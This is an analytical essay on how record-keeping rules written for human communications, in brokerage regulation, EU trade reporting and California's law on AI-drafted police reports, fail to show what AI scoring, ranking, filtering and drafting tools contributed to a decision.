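# Overseeing AI-shaped decisions with rules written for communications

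## What a communications archive keeps and where AI enters a decision

Banks, brokerage firms, police forces and government departments make decisions that outsiders later need to check, and much of that checking relies on documents. A law or a regulator requires the organisation to keep its letters, emails, chat messages and reports, and a supervisor, a court or a journalist reads them when a question comes up. A communications archive is a store of such messages and documents that people sent or received.

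AI systems now contribute to many of the decisions behind those documents. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a study of how American law oversees expert officials, says that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in a government inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Software often contributes early, by scoring an applicant or summarizing a file before any official writes to anyone. The archive may then hold the official's letter but no record of what the software did.

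### How oversight by archive works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates U.S. brokerage firms, described the method in unusual detail in its guidance on reviewing electronic messages, *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007).

A firm first lists the channels its staff may use for business and forbids the others, because a message from a broker's own phone may never reach the archive. FINRA expected firms to ban business messages to the public from personal devices unless the firm could supervise, receive and retain them. The firm then keeps the messages it captures for a set period, where the regulator can get at them. Under FINRA's general rule on supervision, *3110. Supervision*, an inspector must also be able to tell from the retained records who prepared an outgoing letter and who reviewed it.

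Firms cannot read every message, so they use software to search for words and phrases that tend to accompany trouble. They keep the list secret so that brokers cannot avoid the words on it. The technique is crude, and FINRA warned that "guarantee" appears in many firms' standard disclaimers, so a careless search flags every email that carries one. Random sampling covers some of what the search misses, such as images of text, encrypted attachments and messages from brokers who choose their words carefully. FINRA set no minimum percentage, but suggested that firms read more of the mail of employees with a disciplinary history.

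Then a person reviews the selected messages. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. A reviewer who finds a serious problem passes it up to a supervisor, who stays responsible even after delegating the reading. The firm has to record who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem.

The last step is a consequence, such as a correction, compensation for a customer, or discipline. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in advanced AI, a record without this step yields only answerability. The paper reserves the word "accountability" for cases where the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or sanction. Even a complete archive fails at this step if people read it and then don't act on it.

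### Why the method suited offices run by people

The sociologist Max Weber made files part of his definition of the modern office. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1921) wrote that its management rests on written documents, which the office preserves "in their original or draft form". He also described fixed areas of duty, ranks, and a right of appeal from a lower office to a higher one. Such an office produces a useful archive because its officials cannot do their work without writing to each other. An official who needs a colleague's approval has to ask for it, and a superior who hears an appeal needs the papers from below. Nobody has to create the record specially for an inspector.

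Messages also contain evidence of intent. A broker who wants to mislead a customer has to tell the customer something, and two traders who want to collude have to communicate. Their messages often reveal what they knew and what they wanted.

Courts came to depend on the same habit. Judges could not redo the work of expert agencies, so, as Caputo recounts, American administrative law made the agencies compile a record of the information and alternatives they had considered and their reasons, and judges reviewed that record. These records were never complete, because people also settle things in informal conversations. Caputo concedes that legal demands for an official's true reasons have limited effect, since nobody can see into the official's head, and he describes form letters that refuse benefits without making clear to claimants why they lost. Still, a reviewer who found a gap in the file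 could usually find a person to ask about it.

### Five forms of intermediate judgment

An intermediate judgment is a score, flag, ranking, draft or plan that shapes a decision before anyone announces it. People in offices make many of these judgments, but software can now make them in enormous numbers without anyone having to write to anyone else.

A score puts a number on a person or a case. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system combines administrative data into a risk score that supports the screening of child-welfare cases. A flag singles out a case for attention, as when a bank's software marks a card payment as possible fraud and holds it. The keyword hit on a broker's email is also a flag, so the archive's own search contains an intermediate judgment, since a message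 with no hits may never be read.

In a busy office, the order in which cases are ranked can decide their outcome. Kostakis Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, imagines a firm whose AI tool sorts customer complaints and gives one of them low priority. When an investigator asks why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no record connecting that complaint to the tool's output, to any human check or to its final place in the queue.

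An AI-written draft comes with a selection of facts and a framing that the person editing it may never question. A typical example is a letter that an official asks a chatbot to write and then tidies up. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a National Archives memo to US federal agencies, lists first drafts among the common uses of AI in government, along with summaries of documents and meetings. Summaries belong in the same category as drafts, because anyone who relies on one misses what it leaves out.

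An AI agent is software that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal, and its plan divides the task into steps. An agent booking a work trip might start by deciding to look only at flights, and the traveller who approves the ticket would never learn that there was a train. The discarded option matters here as much as the chosen one, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "rejected plans" among the things developers of agents should log.

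The Regulatory Review essay offers a workable threshold by calling a case "AI-influenced" when a model's output changes its routing, its priority or some other consequential step, compared with how the process would otherwise have run. A case should not count merely because software is involved somewhere in the process. This counterfactual test is harder to apply than it looks.

### One letter, three histories

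Suppose a bank refuses a woman's loan application and sends her a letter, signed by a loan officer, explaining that her income is not regular enough to support the repayments.

The officer may have decided alone. He read the bank statements, the payslips and a contract for a permanent job the applicant was about to start, doubted that the job would last, and refused the application.

Or a system may have recommended refusal and supplied the sentence about irregular income, which he then pasted into the letter without opening the file.

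An AI may instead have filtered the file, passing on only the applicant's documents it rated most relevant and leaving out the job contract. The officer saw no recommendation on his screen. He read every page he received, considered the case carefully, and refused the application.

The letter's wording and signature are identical in all three histories. A keyword search treats the copies the same way. A reviewer who draws the letter in a random sample finds nothing wrong with it. Inspectors using a rule that lets them identify who prepared a letter get the same officer's name each time.

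Yet the applicant's complaint differs in each case. If the officer judged alone, she can argue that the contract deserved more weight. If he copied the AI, she can complain that no person considered her application, and the bank has a problem with how its staff work. If the AI filtered the file, the officer did his job and retraining him would not help. The fault is in the filtering, which may have hidden similar contracts from every officer in the bank.

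Questioning the officer would not always reveal the AI's role. An honest officer would admit to copying. But the officer with the filtered file would say, truthfully as far as he knew, that he had read the papers and made up his own mind, just as the officer who judged alone would.

Keeping the AI's output helps only partly. It would show that a recommendation existed, but not whether the officer copied it or reached the same view independently and then noticed that the system agreed. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own judgment or the evidence, is easier to measure across many people in experiments than to establish for one person in an investigation. In the case of the filtered file, the output is an ordinary-looking list of documents, and someone has to compare it with everything the applicant sent in to discover that the contract is missing.

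A human clerk who weeded the file would have left the same letter behind, so the problem did not begin with AI. But the bank could ask the clerk about the contract, and a clerk weeds files for only one desk. Santoro writes that the human reviewer often appears "only at the end of a decision chain". He calls it the "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes when the real discretion lies earlier, in what designers told the system to optimise. His main illustration is an invented city, so the essay shows that this can happen but not how often.

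### Supervising a running system and reviewing it afterwards

One natural response is to have the supervisor step in earlier, while the system is still working. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize laws and standards for conflating "control" with "oversight". They reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. By "oversight" they mainly mean policy, or review after the event, which finds failures, repairs them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one.

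Supervision during operation works only if a person understands what the system is doing and can step in before the harm occurs. Some systems run too fast for that, and others are too opaque. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects the software's own developers often cannot foresee. They use the phrase "veneer of human oversight" for arrangements in which the person's whole job is to approve a result the machine has already computed, and the loan officer who copied the machine's output would be a fair example.

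A later reviewer has more time, but a late review can help repair a failure only if the reviewer can detect it and somebody can undo it or at least soften its effects. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, but it cannot give back the house that an applicant lost while it reconsidered her loan. Even when the harm can't be undone, a late review is useful because managers who expect one take more care and other firms can learn from the result.

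Oversight by archive mostly happens after a message is sent, although brokerage firms must also approve some messages beforehand. Earlier review alone does not solve the problem with the loan letter, because a manager who approves refusals before they are sent sees the same page that an auditor sees a year later. To tell the three histories apart, the manager and the auditor both need information about what happened before the officer wrote the letter.

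### The claim, its rival and four questions

The loan example suggests more generally that oversight based on records of what people said will fail when an AI shaped the decision before anyone said anything.

Regulators can reasonably reply that their rules never depended on the technology and need only extend slightly, to users' prompts and the outputs they receive. FINRA's rules are "intended to be technology neutral" and apply to generative AI as to any other tool, according to a FINRA notice quoted by Thomson Reuters. FINRA reasoned similarly in 2007, when a commenter objected that firms' surveillance systems could not generally capture text messages. It answered that the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and audience, whatever its electronic form.

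In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, takes a similar position in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If staff at a public authority use AI for work, the public's right to request information covers both the prompts and the AI's output. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search them. In *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026), an ICO manager stressed that the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements".

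The existing law had already worked at least once. In March 2025 the UK's technology department (DSIT) answered a request by publishing *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), which contains its minister's prompts and the replies. UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025) reported that he had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. His department told reporters that the chatbot did not replace officials' advice. That may be true, but the transcript shows only what he asked and what came back, so readers can't tell from it whether an answer changed his mind.

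American practice exposes a weakness in the reply. In August 2026 the National Archives explained how the existing records law applies to AI. The explanation partly supports the regulators' case, because an official's reliance on an AI output in making a decision is one of the factors that can make the output a federal record. But the National Archives also recognises "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record and which an agency may destroy once the later one exists. An AI summary that an official worked into a letter would seem to fit that description, so a neutral rule would let the agency discard it like scratch paper.

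Prompts and outputs also suit chatbots better than scoring systems, because no one types a question when software scores every applicant overnight. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) separates records *from* a system, which describe what it did in use, from records *about* it, such as its specifications, test data and risk assessments. The list of documents that reached the loan officer would be a record from the system. If anything can explain why the AI rated a job contract as irrelevant, it is the records about the system, which an archive of prompts and outputs would not include. Recording also changes what people do. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping imposed by accountability rules, so staff may not keep typing candid prompts into an archived chatbot.

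None of this settles the matter in the abstract. Brokerage, police reports, public grants, credit, hiring, content moderation, the EU's AI Act and AI agents each supply a test, and the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. What does the rule oblige someone to keep?
2. Where in the decision did the AI's judgment sit?
3. What could an outside reviewer reconstruct from the material that survived?
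4. How did the institution respond?

A case supports the regulators' reply if the saved prompts and outputs were enough to reconstruct the decision. It supports the claim if a reviewer had everything that people sent and received but still could not tell what the AI contributed. Some failures will support neither, because the rule would have failed just as badly if a human clerk had done the AI's work.

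## Brokerage firms: rules that preserve messages

American brokerage is a demanding test of the claim, because its regulators have fined firms more than a billion dollars for failing to keep messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, wrote the two main rules. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 lists those it must preserve. FINRA also requires firms to supervise their staff and review staff correspondence.

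### Orders, messages and "business as such"

The order memorandum comes closest to describing a decision of all the records in Rule 17a-3. A firm fills one in for every customer order, giving the account, the terms, the times, the price and the employee responsible for the account, but not the customer's reason for placing the order. For retail customers, the firm also records the information it collected from them and gave to them. In 2019 the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which forbids brokers to put their own interest ahead of a retail customer's when they recommend an investment. The SEC did not require a written reason for each recommendation and left firms to judge which recommendations were worth documenting.

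A reviewer who wants to know the reason for a decision looks in the firm's messages. Diamond and Sheridan quote the central passage of Rule 17a-4 in *AI Prompts and Responses*. A firm must preserve "all communications received and copies of all communications sent", including approvals and "inter-office memoranda", if they relate to "its business as such". It must keep them for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

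The rule has included the phrase "business as such" since 1961 without defining it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a law firm's review of the SEC's plans. In 2001 the SEC said only that, as a general principle, whether a message qualifies depends on its content and audience. FINRA later applied the same principle to supervision. An email about a customer's trade clearly qualifies and a lunch invitation clearly does not, but much office writing falls in between. In a federal court in Illinois, the brokerage firm Arete Wealth Management argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague, and that some of its employees' texts, on subjects such as compliance and outside sales, were not about its securities business. The argument failed in February 2026.

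Arete's case came at the end of a long campaign against "off-channel" messages, which are business texts and chats that bypass the archive. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), a letter to the SEC from the industry's main trade association, counts over 90 SEC cases and more than $2.2 billion in penalties. Sidley gives a total of "over $1.1 billion" for the SEC and FINRA together since 2022. That figure matches what sixteen firms agreed to pay the SEC in a single sweep in September 2022, so it probably leaves out the later cases.

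Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the cases had exposed no violations beyond the record-keeping failures. Their objection is somewhat weaker when the evidence of other wrongdoing would have been in the missing messages. Still, firms learned that unrecorded channels are expensive, and they now have to decide whether a chatbot counts as an unrecorded channel.

### Is a prompt a communication?

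Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure for reviewing employees' own securities trades. After several exchanges, his firm adopts the resulting draft, which lacks important elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, he admits that he used ChatGPT and kept neither his prompts nor the replies. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise him. Neither FINRA nor the SEC has settled whether the recordkeeping accusation would be correct.

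The argument against keeping such exchanges is that people communicate with other people but give commands to computers, so a prompt is like a database search or a spreadsheet calculation, which nobody treats as correspondence. That comparison fits a broker who asks a chatbot when a bond matures, but it fits the compliance officer badly because the chatbot composed the firm's policy for him. A search returns documents that exist elsewhere, where an inspector can find them, and a spreadsheet gives the same total to anyone who opens it. A chatbot may write something different next time, so nobody can recover the exchange once he discards it.

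What he did looks more like sending a memo to a junior colleague and getting a draft back. Diamond and Sheridan argue that such an exchange should be retained because it is in natural language, goes back and forth, and functions as a conversation. But the chat window is a design choice. A software company could put the same model behind a button marked "draft procedure", with no visible conversation, and the model would contribute just as much to the policy. A rule that depended on whether the software displays a chat would therefore be easy to evade.

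An even weaker argument is that the SEC meant to cover no one-sided writing except inter-office memoranda, because Rule 17a-4 mentions no other kind. The rule introduces the memoranda with "including", which lawyers normally read as the start of a list of examples.

On the other side, a prompt may be an indirect message to the AI company's employees, who maintain the system and sometimes review what users type. Diamond and Sheridan support this with *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court in New York held in February 2026 that documents a person had obtained from a generative AI system were not privileged. They reason that privilege could fail only if humans could see the exchange. But people can lose privilege by giving a document to an outside company, whether or not anybody there reads it. The theory also produces odd results. The same prompt would be a communication if the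 firm rented its model but not if it ran one on its own machines, and every web search would be a message to the search company.

FINRA has told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI generates them. This guidance covers a chatbot's reply to a customer but not a broker's exchange with a drafting tool, which no investor sees.

A firm might concede that a prompt is a communication but deny that it concerns "business as such", since writing a compliance procedure is not trading securities. After Arete's defeat, a firm would be unwise to rely on this argument. It would not help with a prompt about which fund to recommend, because recommending investments is the firm's business on any reading.

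The best argument for retention is that it would serve the rule's purpose. The exchange would show what the compliance officer asked for, how carefully he checked the answer, and whether he or the machine left the gaps. Diamond and Sheridan warn that if firms may discard it, staff could hide their shortcuts from an investigator. But usefulness can't be the only test, since the rule's drafters left speech out even though recordings of every office conversation would be useful too.

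The SEC's principle does not settle whether prompts are records. A prompt has content, but it has no audience in the sense the SEC meant in 2001, when people who wrote business messages normally expected another person to read them. Even if regulators call the rule technology-neutral, firms may have no way to apply it. A final ruling that prompts are records would still not cover the results of scoring or ranking software, which runs without prompts.

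In the meantime, Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to limit staff to approved tools that save prompts and replies. They think large fines are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership. Opponents in a lawsuit can also demand whatever a firm has saved.

### What FINRA advises

FINRA's advice goes further than the message rule. Each year it publishes a report on what its inspectors have seen and what they consider good practice. According to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's summary of the December 2025 edition, FINRA encouraged firms using generative AI to log prompts and responses and review them over time, track which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors and bias.

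Version tracking is the most interesting item, since nobody sends or receives a model version. It helps a reviewer determine whether a bad recommendation came from a model the firm has since replaced. But the same version can give different answers under different instructions, or pass different cases under a different threshold. To repeat a recommendation, the reviewer needs the exact model version, instructions, settings and thresholds in use when the firm made the decision.

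These are also practices for firms to consider, and FINRA did not add them to the records that Rule 17a-4 requires. A firm without a version history has ignored advice and may have supervised its tools poorly, but that alone does not break the retention rule.

Much of the AI use that FINRA observed happens before anyone writes to a customer. Its 2025 report listed three uses, and its 2026 report added a dozen more. Summarising documents remained the most common. The additions included sorting documents or transactions into categories, judging the tone of a text, and tailoring products to individual customers.

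The 2026 report was also FINRA's first to discuss AI agents. In it, FINRA warned that long chains of agent actions may be hard to reconstruct, and encouraged firms to track what their agents do and decide where a human must step in. The following month, FINRA invited firms to describe how they were approaching the technology (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026).

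FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Because the figure covers only what firms report, it would not include an employee with a private chatbot account, like the imagined compliance officer. It also does not measure how heavily the firms rely on their tools.

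The new report warned that the risks of AI agents, which act with little human checking, "may be compounded by limited auditability". FINRA suggested giving agents narrow access to the firm's systems, keeping detailed logs of their activity, and making clear who can shut them down. It also suggested keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. This last safeguard is more reliable than logging because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the logs. But an agent that cannot trade can still choose the funds a broker recommends. A log may show which files the agent opened while choosing, but much less about why it preferred one fund to another.

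### The industry's case for keeping less

The brokerage industry wants to loosen the rules instead. SIFMA argues that regulators wrote them for formal writing and deliberately left out speech. Many texts now replace short phone calls that firms never had to record, such as one to say "I am running late". SIFMA would limit retention mostly to messages with customers and other firms that bear substantively on the securities business, plus some internal messages. A firm with reasonable policies would no longer break the rule just because some messages went missing.

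SIFMA proposes that "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" should not count as communications. Its draft rule excludes them through a definition that covers only messages exchanged with or among "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. This would settle the dispute over prompts by letting firms discard them.

SIFMA supplied figures the following spring. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) draws on what the association itself calls "small informal surveys" of brokerage firms and investment advisers. It gives ranges without the number of firms that answered, and the firms had an interest in the result. The figures are best read as examples of what some firms experience:

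| What SIFMA asked about | What firms reported |
|---|---|
| Yearly storage cost, brokerage firms | $80,000 to about $37 million |
| Outside vendors used to capture messages | 3 to more than 50 |
| Staff time spent on retention | 2,000 hours at smaller firms, 42,320 at one large firm |
| Had never permanently deleted messages they did not need to keep | 44% of firms |
| Reduction if firms kept only messages to or from registered staff | 15% to 45% |

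The survey's figures for staff time are far above the government's own. In an SEC notice reproduced by FR Tracker, staff estimated that the roughly 3,298 active U.S. brokerage firms each spend an average of 254 hours a year preserving the records covered by Rule 17a-4. The gap may partly reflect who answered the survey, since most brokerage firms are small. The official estimate may also not fully account for the use of chat apps and video calls.

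One of the totals in SIFMA's letter is wrong. SIFMA gives 28 million messages for a typical weekday at large firms and concludes that they keep over a trillion a year. With about 250 working days in a year, 28 million a day comes to about 7 billion, so it would take more than 140 such firms to reach a trillion. In the same paragraph, SIFMA correctly converts 1 million a day at smaller firms to 250 million a year.

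Seven billion messages is still more than any supervisor can use, and SIFMA has a fair point that firms store a lot of rubbish out of fear. But its proposed test for what to keep ignores whether a message affected a decision. Under the 2026 version, a firm would keep an internal message only if it passed between natural persons and at least one of them was registered, meaning licensed to do securities business. SIFMA explains that this would exclude automated messages and "bot-generated content". That would exclude automatic password reminders, but also an automated note telling a broker which customers to call and what to offer them.

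Firms would also no longer have to keep private messages between a registered employee and one colleague, even though these have nothing to do with AI. Two traders at the same firm could then arrange something improper in a one-to-one chat that the firm had no duty to keep.

SIFMA replies that firms would still have the same duty to supervise and could keep whatever they needed to fulfil it. Some surely would, but a retention rule is useful because it covers the records a firm would rather not have, which are the ones it is least likely to keep voluntarily.

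The SEC has signalled sympathy. Its spring 2026 regulatory agenda included changes to the record-keeping rules for brokers and advisers, which it labelled "deregulatory", Sidley reports. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) gave October as the target date and said that the SEC meant to clarify "business as such" or remove it. Removing the phrase could widen or narrow the rule, depending on what replaces it. The SEC's *Rulemaking Activity* page listed no such proposal in early September 2026, and a search of news coverage up to early December found none. As far as the public record shows, the old wording still applies.

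### Two rules that start from the decision

Financial regulators have also tried recording decisions directly. In the European Union, an investment firm that trades a share, bond or other instrument listed on a market must report the trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets out what the report must contain. One field identifies the person or computer algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision (Article 8), and another identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange (Article 9).

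The firm gives each algorithm an identifying code, which must be unique to a particular set of program code or trading strategy. The firm must use it consistently and may never reuse it for something else. A regulator can therefore use the code to find every trade that one algorithm decided on, across thousands of clients and several years. A keyword search through emails can't do this, because the firm's employees may never have written about those trades.

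However, a firm fills in the decision field only when it trades for itself or for a client who has given it a mandate to choose investments. When a client acts on the firm's advice, the client is legally the one who decides, so the field stays empty. The field also holds only one name or code. When several people decide together, the firm enters the person with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Article 9 applies a similar method when people and algorithms share the work of executing a trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, consulted on revising the regulation in 2024 but put the work on hold in 2025 while it looked for ways to simplify reporting.

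The SEC tried a different approach in July 2023, when it proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of "predictive data analytics". The proposal covered nearly any model or algorithm that a firm used to predict or guide investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to examine each tool it used with investors for conflicts of interest, and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put the firm's interest first. It would also have had to keep a list of its tools with the dates of major changes, its written evaluations, and a record of each time someone overrode or disabled a tool, and why.

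In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, these would mostly have been records about a system and left out what a tool did for a particular customer. Industry critics complained that the definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with others from Gary Gensler's time as chair.

### One recommendation in two kinds of record

Suppose a brokerage firm's AI tool ranks exchange-traded funds for each customer every night. Its designers gave extra weight to funds whose managers share revenue with the firm. One customer is a retired teacher with $80,000 in cash. The tool ranks an expensive fund first for her and a cheaper, almost identical fund ninth, but her broker's screen shows only the top five. The broker picks the first fund, asks a chatbot to write a friendly email recommending it, changes two sentences and sends the email. The teacher agrees,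 and he enters the order.

The American archive would hold the email, her reply and an order memorandum with the broker's name on it. If the firm treats prompts as communications, the archive would also hold his request to the chatbot, so a reviewer would learn that an AI had drafted the email. But the request already names the fund, so the reviewer would naturally conclude that the broker had chosen it himself and used AI only for the wording. The saved prompt would make the AI look less important than it was. The archive would not include the ranking or the cheaper fund in ninth place unless the firm happened to save them.

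A human analyst could have made the same biased list, but if she had emailed it to the broker, Rule 17a-4 would have required the firm to keep it as an internal communication. The tool's list is not in the archive because it appeared on a screen and nobody sent it. If the tool had delivered its ranking as an automated message, the current rule would probably cover it, but SIFMA's amendment would let the firm delete it.

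If the firm were in Dublin, under EU rules, the field for the responsible person or algorithm would be blank, because the teacher made the decision herself when she accepted the advice. If she had instead given the firm a mandate to invest for her, the firm would have to fill in the field. It would most likely enter the broker's identification code, because he looked at the list and chose, so the tool would again not appear. The tool's own code would appear only if the firm let the tool buy funds with no broker involved.

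| How the purchase came about | US message archive | EU decision field |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher accepts the broker's recommendation | Email, reply and order memorandum; perhaps the chatbot prompt | Blank |
| The broker buys for her under a mandate, following the ranking | Order memorandum and any messages he wrote | Probably the broker's code |
| The tool buys for her under a mandate | Order memorandum, but no discussion of the choice | The algorithm's code |

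The field is most useful in the fully automatic case, where the messages contain the least information. A regulator who grouped the trades by code might notice that the tool kept buying funds that paid the firm, and could then ask why, since the code alone would not explain it. In the two cases with a broker, which resemble how many firms now use AI, neither the archive nor the field would lead a regulator to the ranking.

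The SEC's withdrawn proposal might have exposed the extra weight given to revenue-sharing funds, since it would have required the firm to look for that kind of conflict. But it would not have shown that the tool ranked a cheaper fund ninth for this customer. To establish that, an investigator would need either the ranking from that night or the teacher's data and the system in use at the time, to rerun the ranking. The proposal would not have required the firm to keep either.

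## Police reports: keeping the AI's first draft

A police report is an officer's account of an incident, and prosecutors often use it to decide whether to charge someone without investigating further. Police departments have always kept the signed version. In some American departments, officers now start from a draft that software wrote, and since January 2026 California has required departments to keep that draft too. The brokerage rules never required firms to keep a tool's intermediate work, so California's rule is a test of whether keeping it solves the problem.

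### From body camera to signature

Axon, which sells body cameras and Tasers, announced Draft One in the spring of 2024. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. He chooses the recordings and the draft's length, and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether he made an arrest. He can type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes a first-person narrative, with bracketed gaps where the recording lacked something the report needs.

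The model works from the spoken words, not the video, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Background noise can cause strange mistakes. In Heber City, a Disney film playing at the scene led to a draft that said an officer had turned into a frog, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). An officer will catch that error, but a subtler one appeared in King County, Washington, where a Draft One report listed an officer at a crime scene who had not been there, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. King County prosecutors stopped accepting AI-assisted reports.

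The officer edits the draft and types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can turn on a setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must delete before he can submit the report. Another setting requires him to change between 10% and 40% of the words. By default, Draft One is set not to draft reports about felonies or arrests, but a department can lift the restriction.

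### What Draft One discarded

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on police records and the company's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not who wrote which words.

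Axon had chosen this design. Its product manager told a police audience that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Disclosure means handing material to the other side in a court case, and a defence lawyer can ask for a stored draft. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. That comparison works for the officer's own revisions, but AI generates the first text in Draft One, and EFF argued that this text should have its own record.

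Some departments could not find the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure line in each report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. When a Colorado department struggled with a similar request, Axon exported a list from its internal tracking.

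Axon also saw value in comparing drafts with finished reports. Its *FAQ* (2025), dated a month before EFF's investigation, describes a programme in which a language model summarises officers' edits to help Axon improve the product. Supervisors and defence lawyers had no equivalent way to compare the two versions.

Police supervisors cannot tell by reading a report closely whether AI helped write it, an experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues suggests. The researchers gave 80 reports to 92 supervisors, who had an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports. Officers had used the AI tool Draft One for 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation. The supervisors did no better than a coin toss at identifying which ones. They approved about 22% of reports, whether or not AI had helped.

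The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile (p = 0.038). This rating measures how accurate a report seemed to its reader, and overall quality scores showed no reliable difference. Axon (2024) had reported better terminology and coherence from its own blinded study with 24 reviewers. The two studies disagree about quality, but the supervisors' failure to identify AI-assisted reports matters more for record-keeping. The experiment reproduced the loan-letter problem, since experienced reviewers could not tell from the final document how it was produced.

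### What California's law requires

California Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. Under that section, each police department must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name every AI program used and to state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice must appear on each page or in the body of the text. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

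The department must keep the "first draft" for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the report. Under a separate provision, a draft does not count as an officer's statement. That presumably stops a lawyer from presenting the draft as the officer's earlier, conflicting account, though the lawyer can still ask why the officer changed it.

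Summaries of the law disagree about how much a department must keep. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note to its clients, says that departments must keep all drafts and record who edited them. An early version of the bill from the California Legislature (2025) covered "all drafts created before the final report". The enacted text covers only the first draft, which it defines as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence", and it does not require a record of edits. A department can therefore comply by keeping only the AI's first draft and the final report.

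Vendors may use a department's information only for the department's purposes or under a court order, but they may also access the data to fix faults, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system. These exceptions are broad enough to allow projects like Axon's analysis of edits.

The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for the final debates, records the main objections. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, feared that the notice would make sound reports look unreliable and that the law might cover spell-checkers. The second fear seems unfounded, because the statute applies its definition of AI to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or enhance an officer's dictated report. The definition may be too narrow, since it arguably doesn't cover an officer typing notes into an ordinary chatbot, or perhaps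 one using Draft One's option to write from typed details without a recording.

Utah's SB 180, also passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and makes officers certify that they checked them for accuracy. But according to EFF, only California requires departments to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer in Utah learns from the disclaimer that software contributed to the report, but has to take the officer's word for how much.

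The public defenders who sponsored California's bill had told legislators that Draft One could already meet the bill's requirements with a change of settings. They were wrong about the requirement to keep the first draft, and Axon had to build a new feature, which it scheduled for December 2025. The feature saves the original AI text without the officer's edits, and is off by default so that departments can update their policies first. Another setting deletes the draft when the department deletes the recording. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings, as many in California presumably must.

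### Comparing one draft with the signed report

Suppose an officer questions a man named Cole about a stolen bicycle. Draft One writes two sentences, and the officer changes one of them before signing:

| Saved AI draft | Signed report |
|---|---|
| I asked Cole whether he had taken the bicycle, and he admitted that he had. | I asked Cole whether he had taken the bicycle, and he admitted that he had. |
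| He told me that the key to the lock was in his jacket. | He clenched his fists and stepped towards me, then told me that the key to the lock was in his jacket. |

Cole's lawyer sees that "admitted" was in the AI's draft. The audit trail identifies the recording, so she listens to it and hears Cole say "yeah" twice while the officer is still asking the question. EFF had warned that software might turn a listener's "yeah" into a confession. The officer adopted the word when he signed the report, but the lawyer can now ask him whether he remembers a confession or just left the draft's sentence unchanged.

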